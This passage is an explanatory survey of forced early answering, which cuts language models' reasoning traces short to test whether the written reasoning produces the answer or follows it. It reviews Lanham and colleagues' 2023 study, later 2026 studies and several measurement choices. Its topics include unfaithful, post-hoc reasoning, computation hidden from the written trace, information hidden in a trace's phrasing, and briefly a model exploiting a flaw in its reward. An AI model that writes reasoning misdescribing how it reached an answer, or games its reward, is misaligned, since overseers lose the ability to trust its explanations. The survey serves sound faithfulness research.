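# Forced early answering: what cutting a language model's reasoning short shows about when its answer is settled

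## Where the method came from and what it was meant to test

Forced early answering is an experiment on language models that write out their reasoning before they answer a question. A researcher deletes everything in the reasoning after a chosen point and makes the model answer from what is left, without reasoning further. Repeating this at many points shows when the model's answer stops changing. Researchers use this to judge whether the written reasoning produces the answer or follows a choice the model has already made.

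The test comes from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). In their example, the question is "5! equals what?", where 5! means the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 5. In three short lines, the model expands 5! as 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5, works out the product as 120, and gives 120 as its final answer. The researcher then deletes the last two lines and asks for the final answer again. This time the model gives 50, so its original answer evidently depended on the deleted lines.

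If the model had given 120 from the expansion alone, the last two lines would look unnecessary, but it would be hard to say why. The model may have memorised 5!, in which case it would have reached 120 from any starting point, or it may have done the multiplication internally as it answered. Much of the argument over this method is about how to tell such cases apart.

### Traces, models and faithfulness

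A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and each new token depends on all the text before it. The step-by-step text before the final answer is the reasoning trace, which most of the literature calls a chain of thought. Because the trace is part of the model's input when it produces the answer, the trace can affect the answer, but it does not have to. Lanham and colleagues write that the order of the two "does not imply a causal" relationship.

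Models come to write reasoning traces in different ways, which may affect how much they depend on the traces. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compares three kinds of model. One is the instruction-tuned model, such as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which developers train on example responses and human feedback to follow requests well. It gets no special training in long reasoning and typically writes a trace because it is prompted to.

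A reinforcement-learned reasoning model gets its habit of reasoning from a reward for correct final answers. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI describes how this works in its purest form, a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The model attempted mathematics, coding and logic problems whose answers a program could check. It earned one reward for a correct answer and another, equally weighted, for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. No reward depended on what the reasoning contained. Over the course of training the traces lengthened into the thousands of tokens, and the model began to check its work and try alternative approaches. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Such training favours text that helps the model get the answer right, and it leaves open whether that text also describes how the model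 got there. (The finished DeepSeek-R1 went through further stages, some of which did reward readable text and responses that people prefer.)

Developers make a distilled reasoning model by training a smaller model on the traces and answers of a stronger reasoning model. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, for instance, was trained on those of DeepSeek-R1. Lewis-Lim and colleagues note that the distilled R1 models had no later training on human feedback, which might have pushed their traces towards what people like to read.

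These tests are ultimately meant to assess faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction. They separate this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. In their example, a judge receives a prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation that has nothing to do with how the model arrived at the prediction.

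Two of Jacovi and Goldberg's guidelines help explain the design of the 2023 experiment. First, they argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Second, a test should not depend on knowing the right answers, since a model's mistakes need explaining as much as its successes. Forced early answering meets both conditions. The researcher cuts the trace short and measures answer agreement, which is whether the forced early answer matches the answer the same model gives after the full trace, correct or not. Jacovi and Goldberg also ask for degrees of faithfulness instead of a yes-or-no verdict, arguing that every explanation simplifies and a determined critic can always find a counterexample.

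Post-hoc reasoning is reasoning that a model writes after its conclusion is fixed. Precommitment is the internal state that would make reasoning post-hoc. It is present before the trace or early in it, and it fixes the answer regardless of the later reasoning. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses a slightly narrower term, "pre-committed answer", for an answer that the model has determined before the trace begins.

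Under the final clause of the definition of precommitment, a model can have an early answer without being committed to it. It might lean towards option (B) before writing a word, for example, and still abandon it when it finds a reason to in the trace. Cox and colleagues therefore ask separately whether an answer forms before the trace and whether contrary reasoning can override it. Cutting a trace short mainly helps answer the first question.

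### The 2023 experiment

Tamera Lanham led the project at Anthropic. People often claimed that language models become easier to understand, and so safer to rely on in settings such as medicine, when they write out their reasoning. That is true only if the reasoning is faithful, and Miles Turpin and co-workers had recently shown that it sometimes is not. When they added a bias to the prompt, models gave the biased answer and wrote an explanation that never mentioned the bias. Turpin's team had designed those prompts to mislead, so Lanham and colleagues wanted to know whether models' reasoning is faithful on ordinary questions.

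The researchers could not directly observe the model's internal process, so they listed ways a trace could be unfaithful and designed a test for each. The trace might be post-hoc, written after the model had already settled on its answer. It might help only because the extra tokens let the model do more computation before it answers that the text does not describe. Or its phrasing might carry information that human readers would miss. Passing one test was meant to make one kind of failure less likely, not to prove that the trace was faithful.

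The main subject was an assistant with 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Anthropic had tuned it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards responses that people prefer. Even though Anthropic used reinforcement learning, the assistant counts as an instruction-tuned model because it had not been trained to reason at length to reach correct answers.

The model answered multiple-choice questions from eight collections. ARC Easy, ARC Challenge and OpenBookQA contain school science questions. MMLU covers 57 subjects, mostly with exam questions, and TruthfulQA contains questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions. HellaSwag questions involve choosing the best continuation of a text. LogiQA contains logic problems from China's civil service examination, and AQuA contains algebra word problems.

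In one AQuA question, 30% of an imaginary people own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The task was to find the share of the whole population that owns at least four. The model restated the two percentages, multiplied them to get 7.2%, and named option (D). The researchers then asked, "Given all of the above, what's the single, most likely answer?" They wrote the start of the reply themselves, up to an opening bracket, so that only the letter was missing, and recorded the probability the model gave to each option.

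For every question they collected 100 traces, sampling with some randomness so that the traces differed. They cut each trace before the first sentence, which left no reasoning, and then after every sentence. At each cut they asked the same closing question and recorded whether the answer matched the one from the complete trace. The traces averaged four sentences, and 89% had three to six. A typical trace therefore gives four informative cuts, because the fifth leaves the trace complete and the answer matches by definition.

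A truncation curve plots agreement against the share of the trace the model was allowed to keep. The researchers summarised each task's curves by the area over the curve (AOC), which is larger when the model needed more of its trace to reach its final answer. The table gives their results and those of a companion test in which they added mistakes to the trace.

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning (%) | Accuracy with reasoning (%) | Change (points) | AOC, trace cut short | AOC, mistake added |
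|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 28 | 43 | +15.3 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA | 42 | 43 | +1.0 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU | 68 | 71 | +3.8 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag | 71 | 66 | −4.7 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| TruthfulQA | 59 | 63 | +4.4 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| OpenBookQA | 82 | 84 | +2.7 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| ARC Challenge | 88 | 90 | +2.3 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| ARC Easy | 96 | 96 | +0.8 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

On the three science collections, the reasoning changed the model's answer less than 10% of the time, so agreement was high from the start and the curve is flat. On AQuA, the reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time, and the curve rises late because agreement stayed low until the final two sentences. Lanham and colleagues concluded that the amount of post-hoc reasoning varies greatly from task to task, with a lot of it in school science and little in algebra.

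They were surprised by how weakly the AOC followed the benefit of reasoning. LogiQA has the second-largest AOC, but reasoning raised accuracy there by only about one point. On HellaSwag, reasoning made the model less accurate, yet the AOC equals that of MMLU, where reasoning helped. These results are less surprising given that a large AOC shows that reasoning changed the answers, but not whether it improved them. On LogiQA, the model was wrong more often than right with or without reasoning, so many answers could change from one wrong option to another, or from right to wrong about as often as the reverse.

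At the other end of the table, the curve for ARC Easy is flat mostly because the model is nearly always right, with or without reasoning. A model that is right 96% of the time both ways must give the same answer in at least 92% of cases, whatever it is doing internally.

### Mistakes, dots and paraphrases

The companion test with added mistakes is another way to study the same question. A second model rewrote one sentence of the trace to contain an error, and the assistant continued reasoning from there. In the television example, the error changed 24% to 20%. The assistant multiplied 20% by 30% and got 6%, which was not among the options, and then answered (C), 4.67%. The researchers estimated that the procedure produced a plausible mistake at least 80% of the time.

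The tasks came out in almost the same order as before, with only HellaSwag and MMLU changing places, but the AOC was larger on every task. After the mistake, the assistant generated the rest of the trace afresh, and fresh sampling will change some answers even when the mistake has no effect. The larger AOCs are therefore not enough on their own to show that the model keeps some answers when the remaining reasoning is removed but changes them when the reasoning points elsewhere. If it does, the model had an early answer in those cases, but one that was not firmly settled.

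Lanham and colleagues tested whether extra computation explained the benefit of reasoning by replacing the trace with rows of dots, trying every length up to that of the longest real trace for the question. Accuracy did not rise on any task, and it fell slightly on TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA. More recently, *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that many frontier models do gain accuracy on arithmetic when the prompt includes meaningless filler, such as the numbers from 1 to 100. Gemini 3 Flash and the Claude Opus models gained the most, and GPT-5.5 went from 98.5% to 100% on four-digit multiplication, while GLM-5 showed no significant improvement. The tasks and filler differ from those used in 2023, so the new result does not overturn the earlier finding for the older model, but we can no longer assume that a current model works only through the steps it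 writes down.

The remaining test checked whether the wording of the traces carried hidden information. Another model, which could not see the question, paraphrased the opening of each trace, and the assistant continued from the paraphrase. Accuracy barely changed on almost every task, so the exact phrasing was not an important part of whatever the traces contributed.

### Model size and addition problems

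The researchers found that the model's answers depended little on the trace in several tasks, so they asked whether a different model's answers would depend on it more. They tested a series of similarly trained assistants, from 810 million to 175 billion parameters, with a version of the test that needs less compute because it compares only the answer with no reasoning and the answer with all of it. This comparison gives the leftmost point of the truncation curve, which had predicted the ranking of tasks by AOC well on the large model.

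On seven of the eight tasks, the 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model. On six of the eight, all except AQuA and LogiQA, it changed its answer more often than any other model in the series, including the smaller ones. The smaller models gained little or no accuracy from reasoning, and Lanham and colleagues suspected that they were not yet capable enough to use it. The main finding was that reasoning becomes less faithful as models grow more capable. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović later challenged this conclusion in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024).

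Addition problems let the researchers set the difficulty. Each problem had 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers of two or three digits, and the model had to write the sum rather than choose from options. An easy problem was 264 + 964. A harder one had eight two-digit numbers, which the 175-billion-parameter model added in pairs to get 492. At every level of difficulty, larger models were more likely to give the same answer with and without reasoning. Each model was also more likely to do so on easier problems.

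Lanham and colleagues concluded that someone who needs faithful reasoning on an easy task may do better with a less capable model. But their measure detects dependence on the trace only when the answer changes, and a model that can already add two numbers without writing out the steps will give the same answer when its trace is cut short. The experiment clearly shows that capable models can often do without the trace on easy problems, but counting changed answers cannot establish whether the traces they write on those problems misdescribe anything.

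The researchers cautioned that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful, and that reasoning can be unfaithful without being post-hoc. A model might multiply 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 internally before it writes anything, then write out exactly those steps. The text would come too late to influence the answer but would still accurately describe how the model reached it. The researchers had a more modest reason for caring about post-hoc reasoning. If a trace does not affect the answer, there is no strong reason to trust it as an explanation, while a trace that does affect the answer can mislead in fewer ways. They also listed as a key limitation that they could not say how much weight each of their tests deserved, because they had no independent access to the model's internal process.

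Later work keeps returning to one inference in their procedure. If further steps no longer change the model's answer, they wrote, then "it stands to reason" that those steps came after the conclusion was inevitable. But cutting the reasoning short shows only what the model answers at that point. The answer was inevitable only if the model would still have given it had the reasoning continued differently, which the procedure doesn't test.

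### From four sentences to thousands of tokens

A four-sentence trace leaves little room for an answer to settle early. The 2023 assistant almost always stated its answer in the closing steps, so the last cuts could show high agreement just because the text that was kept already contained the answer. Newer traces can be much longer. According to *Entropy After &lt;/Think&gt; for reasoning model early exiting* (2025), a prompt to think step by step often yields a few hundred tokens, while models trained specifically to reason often write more than 5,000.

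The structure of the trace changed as well. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) counts the points where a model proposes an answer it could plausibly stop at. Across the models and datasets studied, a trace contains about eight such proposals on average, and around 87% of the time they are all the same answer. After each proposal, the model typically goes back to check or revise its work. A cut partway through such a trace may therefore fall after the answer has already appeared several times, which could not happen in a short calculation that ends with its result. If the forced early answer then matches the final one, the model may just be repeating what it has written, so the match is compatible with the answer having come entirely from the earlier reasoning.

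Long traces also made it useful to know where the answer settles, because every token adds time and expense. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) applies the 2023 procedure, which it calls forced answering, to reasoning models, and other researchers use it to decide when a model could safely stop. Researchers disagree about what the resulting curves mean.

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, argue that answers settle early and that much of the remaining reasoning explains a decision already made. In Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, they count an average of 760 tokens after the last change of answer. A rival explanation builds on Bentham and colleagues' objection to the result on model size. It holds that agreement between early and final answers mostly reflects how hard the question is for the model, and that a flat curve may mean only that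 the model could have answered correctly from any point.

Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, question whether a forced answer shows what the model has concluded. The answering cue, the text a researcher adds after the cut to get an answer, produces one whether or not the reasoning has reached one. When they cut the trace in its first tenth and tried two differently worded cues at the same point, the answers differed 54% of the time. By this account, the 50 in the factorial example may have been a product of the early cue rather than an answer the model had reached for 5!.

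## How a truncation curve is built and summarised

All three positions rest on the same kind of data, and part of the disagreement comes from how researchers collect and summarise it. The 2023 experiment needed about five forced answers per trace. For a trace of several thousand tokens, researchers must decide where to cut, how to make the model answer, and which feature of a long list of forced answers to report.

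### From a frozen trace to a list of answers

The researcher first lets the model reason to the end, then saves the trace and its final answer. Mo and colleagues call the saved trace frozen. They force answers only on copies of its opening portions, so no forced answer becomes part of the reasoning they are studying. Some traces reach the token limit before the model finishes. Mo and colleagues excluded 32 such traces out of 684 when they compared positions within a trace, because "halfway through" has no clear meaning for an unfinished trace. Lorup (2026) keeps such traces in *Concise-9B*, forces an answer at the limit of about 32,000 tokens and treats that answer as final.

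The researcher then splits the trace into steps. Datta and colleagues cut after every sentence. Lewis-Lim and colleagues cut at double line breaks, which they told the models to insert after each step. Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, cut at paragraph breaks and before sentences that open with words such as "Wait" or "Therefore", then merge any piece shorter than 12 words into the one before it. Others cut at fixed intervals, which are 30 tokens long in *Self-Commitment Latency* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 64 in Mo and colleagues' densest measurements and 2,048 in Lorup's.

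Small steps locate a change of answer more exactly but require more forced answers. Large steps can distort comparisons between models. Lorup takes no forced answer from a trace shorter than 3,072 tokens and counts it as settling at its end. Of the 3,551 traces from each model, this rule applied to 402 from Qwen3.5-9B and 822 from a version that Lorup had trained to reason more briefly. Lorup acknowledges that the grid therefore affects the two models differently.

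A reasoning model writes its trace between a marker that opens the thinking block and one that closes it. To force an answer, the researcher puts the closing marker after the cut and adds the answering cue. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) uses "Therefore, the final answer is", followed by the start of the box in which models usually present mathematical answers. Datta and colleagues fit the cue to the task. For multiple choice, they write the start of a short structured reply so that the next token has to be the option letter.

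Closing the thinking block does not always stop the reasoning. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) reports that models with thinking switched off often reason in their visible reply before they answer, least on yes-or-no questions and most on open-ended ones. If the researcher lets this happen when all the reasoning has been cut, the leftmost point of the curve includes some reasoning, and the curve looks flatter than it should. Limiting the length of the reply helps. In tests on four-digit and six-digit arithmetic, *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) allows 16 tokens for an intermediate answer and excludes replies that resume the calculation. But a model probably resumes calculating most often when it has no answer ready, so excluding those replies may make its answers look more settled than they are.

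Most researchers decode greedily, taking the most probable token each time. This gives one repeatable answer per cut, but it hides any shift in probability that doesn't change the leading answer. Shen and colleagues sample five answers at each cut and record the share that match. The results also depend on which model answers. Zhai and colleagues gave the same partial traces to GPT-4o-mini, a model without special training in reasoning. On a set of competition mathematics problems, 91% of Qwen3-30B-Thinking's steps were dispensable on average when it answered from its own partial traces, but only 31% were when GPT-4o-mini answered. Much of the 91% therefore depends on what the answering model can do with a partial trace.

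Finally, the researcher compares each forced answer with the final one. "B" and "(B)" should count as the same answer, and so should 0.5 and 1/2. Scalena and colleagues use algebra software to recognise equivalent expressions. Free text is harder to compare. When the answer is a search query, Datta and colleagues convert both queries to vectors and count them as equal if their cosine similarity is at least 0.9. A lower threshold would give more matches and a flatter curve.

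Researchers also differ in what they treat as the final answer. Scalena and colleagues use the forced answer after the complete trace, so agreement at the last point is 100% by definition. Lorup uses the model's unprompted answer when there is one, and a forced answer close to the end can still differ from it.

### The measures

Suppose a trace has n steps. Let A₀ be the forced answer with no reasoning, Aᵢ the forced answer after step i, and Aₙ the final answer. When the model keeps a share x of each trace, the height of the truncation curve is

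a(x) = (traces whose forced answer at x equals their final answer) ÷ (all traces)

The area over the curve is

AOC = ∫₀¹ [1 − a(x)] dx

A researcher measures agreement only at certain cuts and can estimate the area by joining neighbouring points with straight lines (the trapezoid rule). Lanham and colleagues drew a separate curve for each trace length, because the cuts in a three-sentence trace fall at different fractions of its length than those in a six-sentence trace. They then averaged the areas, weighting each by the number of traces of that length.

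Shen and colleagues take the plain average of one minus agreement over all cuts, which is nearly the same quantity. They also record the earliest point at which at least four of their five sampled answers match. They tested these measures on 50 grade-school arithmetic problems by giving a small instruction-tuned model the right answer as a hint. The median of their average fell from 0.66 without the hint to 0 with it. This kind of measure therefore responds when the answer is available before the reasoning starts.

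The other common measures describe single traces.

| Measure | Formula | What it locates |
|---|---|---|
| Last answer switch | s = max { i : Aᵢ ≠ Aᵢ₊₁ } | The last change of answer; the settling point is step s + 1 |
| First correct forced answer | f = min { i ≥ 1 : Aᵢ = correct answer } | The earliest success; a share 1 − f/n of the steps comes after it |
| Confidence trajectory | cᵢ = P(Aₙ, given the question and steps 1 to i) | The probability of the eventual final answer after each step |
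| Largest single jump | j = the i that maximises cᵢ − cᵢ₋₁ | The step that raises this probability most |
| Hold-for-k smoothing | Hᵢ = Aᵢ if the latest k forced answers are identical; otherwise Hᵢ = Hᵢ₋₁ | A list of answers without brief changes |

Datta and colleagues use s to mark the last answer switch and set it to −1 when the answer never changes, which puts the settling point at step 0. Their averages for the number of tokens after the last switch seem to exclude traces with no switch. When choosing a software tool, Qwen3-4B never changed its answer in 97.7% of traces, yet they report that 41.3% of reasoning tokens came after the last switch. That figure would be close to 100% if they had counted the unchanging traces as settled from the start.

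Zhai and colleagues look for the first correct forced answer starting at step 1, not step 0, so a question the model could answer without any reasoning still counts as needing one step. The share of redundant steps for such a question is 90% if the model writes ten steps and 98% if it writes fifty, although the model needed none of them.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues use the confidence trajectory because an unchanged answer does not prove that the reasoning was post-hoc. The model may have considered an alternative before returning to its original answer, and a shift in probability may show this even if the answer never changes. For multiple-choice questions, they compute the probability over the available options. Open answers are harder because researchers often read only the first token, and different answers can share it. In the model Scalena and colleagues tested, for example, 49 has the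 same first token as 420 and 406. They discard traces with such collisions, which removes about 9% overall but 57% of those from one Gemma model on the 2025 AIME.

Scalena and colleagues call the step with the largest jump in probability the commitment boundary. Their main text describes this probability as the model's confidence in any answer, while an appendix uses the probability of the final answer's first token. The table above follows the appendix. Under the main text's definition, the largest jump could mark the point where the model became confident in an answer it later dropped.

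### One trace, three claims

An invented trace shows how much the choice of measure matters. The question has four options, the trace has ten steps, and the final answer, D, is correct.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | B | C | C | B | C | D | D | C | D | D | D |
| Matches final answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
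| After hold-for-2 smoothing | B | B | C | C | C | C | D | D | D | D | D |

The forced answer first matches the final answer, D, at step 5, with 50% of the steps left. It goes back to C at step 7 and switches to D for the last time at step 8, so it is settled from step 8, with 20% of the steps left. Under hold-for-2 smoothing, a new answer counts only once it has appeared twice in a row. D counts from step 6 and the single C at step 7 does not count, so the smoothed answer is settled from step 6, with 40% of the steps left.

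The AOC is the area under one minus agreement, which is 1 at steps 0 to 4 and at step 7, and 0 elsewhere. The trapezoid rule gives the two end points half weight, so the AOC is 0.1 × (0.5 + 5) = 0.55.

A researcher could therefore report that 50%, 40% or 20% of this reasoning was redundant, and each figure would be arithmetically correct. The 50% figure counts from the first cut that produced D, and the 20% figure counts from the point after which every cut produced D. The 40% figure assumes that the C at step 7 was noise. If the model was really reconsidering, smoothing has removed the event that matters most to a study of precommitment.

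Smoothing makes a large difference in real data too. Datta and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B produces an average of 760 tokens after its last change of answer. This appears to be a smoothed figure, since the four task averages in their results have a mean of 756 with smoothing and 549 without it.

The formula can also erase a change of answer at the end of a trace. If the forced answer is B at steps 0 to 9 and D at step 10, hold-for-2 smoothing turns the whole list into B, and the trace counts as one in which the answer never changed. A researcher can catch this by checking that the smoothed list still ends in the model's final answer.

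If the invented trace is cut only after every second step, the answers are B, C, C, D, D, D. The answer now looks settled from step 6, and the share of steps after that point doubles from 20% to 40%. Lorup argues that widely spaced cuts make the measured redundancy smaller than the true value, because an answer can settle before the cut that first reveals it. This holds if the answer settles only once. If it flips back and forth, widely spaced cuts can miss a flip and make the redundancy look larger.

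The largest jump in probability can occur at yet another step. Suppose the probability of D rises from 0.20 to 0.55 at step 5, drops to 0.40 at step 7 and rises to 0.70 at step 8. The largest jump, 0.35, is at step 5, three steps before the answer settles.

All of these percentages count steps, which differ in length. If steps 9 and 10 are long checks of the result, they may hold half the tokens in the trace. Pooling tokens across traces also changes the figure. On Lorup's harder problems, the median trace from Qwen3.5-9B settles 35% of the way through, leaving 65% of the trace after the settling point, but only 54% of the tokens pooled across all traces come after it. The pooled figure is lower because long traces count for more in it, and the longest ones, which hit the token limit, had only 36% of their tokens after the settling point.

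### What averages hide

Most published curves are averages over many traces, and an average can have a shape that no single trace has. Suppose there are ten traces of ten steps each, and the probability of the final answer jumps from 0 to 1 at step 1 in the first trace, at step 2 in the second, and so on. The average rises in a straight line from 0 to 1, and its AOC is 0.5. Ten traces in which the probability grows by 0.1 at every step produce the same line and AOC, so a reader cannot tell sudden decisions from gradual ones from the average alone.

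Real traces often look more like the sudden kind. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) describes a trace in which the model derives the inequality that gives a minimum value of 16. The probability of the answer is still 0.00 after that step and reaches 1.00 only at the next, where the model writes that the minimum is 16. In another trace, the probability is 0.97 from the first step and moves by no more than 0.03 while the model works out the average speeds of five runners. Averaging these two traces would give a curve that resembles neither, starting near one half and then rising.

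Scalena and colleagues measured this on 3,119 traces from gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. The largest jump in a trace was typically 4.6 times the second largest, and the probabilities clustered near their starting and ending values. However, they selected only traces in which the model failed without reasoning and the reasoning raised the probability of the correct answer by at least 0.5. The result therefore does not cover questions the model could answer without reasoning, which produce flat curves.

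One remedy is to line the traces up at their largest jump before averaging, as Scalena and colleagues do in some of their plots. This keeps a sudden change visible, but it will also produce a rise at that point from random fluctuations, because the traces are lined up where each one rises most.

Lorup avoids the problem by plotting the share of traces that have settled by each point. This curve can never fall or lie above the truncation curve from the same cuts, because every settled trace matches its final answer. The gap between the two curves at each point is the share of traces that match their final answer there but later change before returning to it. The invented trace counts toward this gap at steps 5 and 6.

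### Chance agreement

A model that guesses at random among four options will match its final answer 25% of the time, whatever that answer is. A curve for a four-option task therefore starts near 25% even if the model is only guessing, while a curve for open answers can start near zero. If a model guesses until the last moment of a long trace, its AOC will be about 0.75 on four-option questions and nearly 1 on open ones, even though it depends on the trace equally in both cases.

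A researcher can adjust agreement a for a guessing rate g by computing (a − g) ÷ (1 − g), which is 0 at chance and 1 at complete agreement. On AQuA, the algebra task in the 2023 experiment, agreement without reasoning was below 40%. The AQuA question described earlier had five options. If that is typical, g is 20% and the rescaled agreement is below 25%.

The true guessing rate can also be higher than one divided by the number of options. If a model tends to choose (A) when it is unsure, and (A) is also common among its final answers, its forced and final answers will match more often than random guesses would. The researcher can estimate the guessing rate by pairing each forced answer with the final answer to a different question and measuring how often they match.

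Chance affects the first correct forced answer most, because every extra cut gives the model another guess. Five independent guesses among four options include the correct one 76% of the time. The real figure will be lower because successive forced answers from one trace are not independent. Even so, the measure is still biased towards finding early success on multiple-choice questions. Zhai and colleagues largely avoid this problem by using mathematics problems with open answers. *Drop the Act* (2026) applies the same measure to several tasks, including multiple choice, and labels every step after the first correct forced answer "performative".

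### Agreement is not correctness

The relevant measure for precommitment is how often the forced answer agrees with the model's final answer, since that final answer may be wrong. Many studies instead track correctness, which shows how much of the trace the model needs to solve the problem. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026), for example, measures the area under an accuracy curve. It also counts how often the truncated trace already contains the right answer, since the model may then simply be copying it. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) replaces agreement with the expected reward of the forced answer to detect when a model is exploiting a flaw in how its answers are rewarded.

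If the correct option in the invented trace were C instead, the model would have been right at step 1 and wrong at the end. Zhai and colleagues would exclude the trace, because they measure redundancy only when the final answer is correct. Under the rule in *Drop the Act*, all nine later steps would count as performative, even though they changed the answer from C to D. The agreement measures would not change, because the model's final answer would still be D.

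Mo and colleagues counted real cases of this kind by simulating a rule that stops the reasoning once 12 successive forced answers agree. In 216 cases, the rule stopped at an answer that differed from the final answer of the full trace. The early answer was wrong and the final one right in 155 of these, the early answer was right and the final one wrong in 16, and both were wrong in 45. The net loss in accuracy is only 139 correct answers, because the 16 gains offset some of the 155 losses and the other 45 cases have no effect, but the answer changed in all 216.

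*When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) reports that a model can also settle early on a wrong answer. On Lorup's harder problems, 59% of the tokens in completed traces with wrong answers came after the settling point, compared with 65% in completed traces with correct answers. Studying only correct traces, as Zhai and colleagues do with 1,880 of the 2,520 they collected, can therefore raise the measured redundancy. It also leaves out the most harmful cases, in which the model settles early on a mistake and the remaining reasoning doesn't correct it.

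## The case that answers settle early and the rest is explanation

If a model's forced answer stops changing a third of the way through its trace, a natural reading is that the answer is settled by then and the rest of the trace only explains or rechecks it. Three studies from 2026 support this reading. Datta and colleagues count how often the answer changes and how much text follows the last change. Scalena and colleagues look for the sentence where the model reaches its answer, then damage the text before and after it. Zhai and colleagues measure how little of a trace is enough for a correct answer, and argue that the usual way of rewarding reasoning models makes excess reasoning inevitable.

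This reading claims that the answer reaches its final form well before the trace ends, and that the later text has no effect on it. A truncation curve gives direct evidence about the first claim. The second needs other evidence, and supporters state it with varying confidence. Datta and colleagues write that text after a fixed answer "may constitute post-decision explanation". IIIT Hyderabad (2026), summarizing Ayan Datta's thesis on the same method, more firmly calls the late tokens "primarily" post-hoc justification.

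### How often the answer changes

Datta and colleagues tested four Qwen3 models, with 4 to 30 billion parameters, and gpt-oss-20b at medium and high reasoning effort. The models answered multiple-choice questions and questions with numeric answers, wrote search queries, and chose a software tool from a list. The researchers collected 1,000 traces for each task except the numeric questions, which had 500.

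Their main result is that Qwen3-4B changes its answer in only 32% of queries and writes an average of 760 tokens after the last change. These averages cover very different tasks. The first four rows of the table give the published results for Qwen3-4B, converted to show how often the answer changed. The last two rows average them in two ways.

| Task | Traces | Answer changed (%) | Answer changed, after smoothing (%) | Tokens after last change, after smoothing |
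|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 1,000 | 41.4 | 33.0 | 867 |
| Numeric answer | 500 | 80.6 | 76.5 | 1,193 |
| Search query | 1,000 | 46.5 | 37.0 | 107 |
| Tool choice | 1,000 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 856 |
| Plain average | | 42.7 | 36.9 | 756 |
| Average weighted by traces | | 37.3 | 31.3 | 693 |

The closest match to the headline 32% is 31.3%, which comes from smoothing the answers and weighting each task by its number of traces. A plain average of the tasks gives 43%, or 37% after smoothing. The 760-token figure is closest to the plain average, so the two headline figures appear to use different weights.

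The 32% also depends heavily on the mix of tasks. Tool choice makes up two sevenths of the data, and Qwen3-4B kept the same tool from start to finish in about 98% of those traces. Excluding tool choice raises the weighted figure to 43% with smoothing and 51% without smoothing. On numeric questions, which are closest to what most people mean by reasoning, the model changed its answer four times out of five.

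The headline understates the case in one respect, though, because the published averages seem to leave out traces in which the answer never changed. If we count those traces as 100% and use the published, unsmoothed percentages for the others, the share of reasoning that comes after the answer settles is about 73% for multiple choice, 54% for numeric answers, 84% for search queries and 99% for tool choice.

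Raising gpt-oss-20b's reasoning effort from medium to high disproportionately added text after its answer had stopped changing. The share of tokens after the last change rose on all four tasks. On numeric questions, it rose from 25% to 40%, and the average number of such tokens rose from 307 to 824.

Datta and colleagues also tried three harder benchmarks: Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level academic questions), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), and the 2026 AIME.

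| Benchmark | Accuracy (%) | Answer never changed (%) | Changes per trace | Tokens after last change (%) | Tokens after last change, after smoothing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5.2 | 39.2 | 10.8 | 49.9 | 67.1 |
| GPQA Diamond | 56.1 | 35.5 | 10.9 | 45.7 | 59.8 |
| AIME 2026 | 72.7 | 27.2 | 14.3 | 16.4 | 32.9 |

They summarise these results as 32–67% of tokens coming after the last change in the smoothed answer, or 16–50% without smoothing. On the AIME, which has only 30 problems a year, the unsmoothed answers kept changing until five sixths of the reasoning was over.

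Humanity's Last Exam provides some of the best support for this view because only 5% of traces ended with a correct answer. The answer never changed in 39% of traces, so at least 34% kept the same wrong answer from beginning to end. Already knowing the solution can't explain why the model kept those answers. The model may have been biased toward keeping them, or it may have been repeating a guess that its reasoning never improved.

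The numeric results have a technical weakness. Datta and colleagues kept only questions whose correct answer is a single token. Qwen3 models split numbers into digits, so this rule seems to leave only numeric answers from 0 to 9. The researchers also read the answer from the next token alone, so an intermediate answer of 40 would count as a match if the final answer is 4.

Datta and colleagues also trained a probe on Qwen3-4B's activations to predict whether the current forced answer would be the final one. A single probe trained on all four tasks did about as well as separate probes for each, and using it to stop early saved around 500 tokens per query and lowered accuracy by under 2%. They take this as a sign that the model has a general internal signal for when more reasoning is unlikely to change the answer. Such a signal would be consistent with precommitment, but also with a model that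 can tell easy questions from hard ones.

### The sentence where the answer arrives

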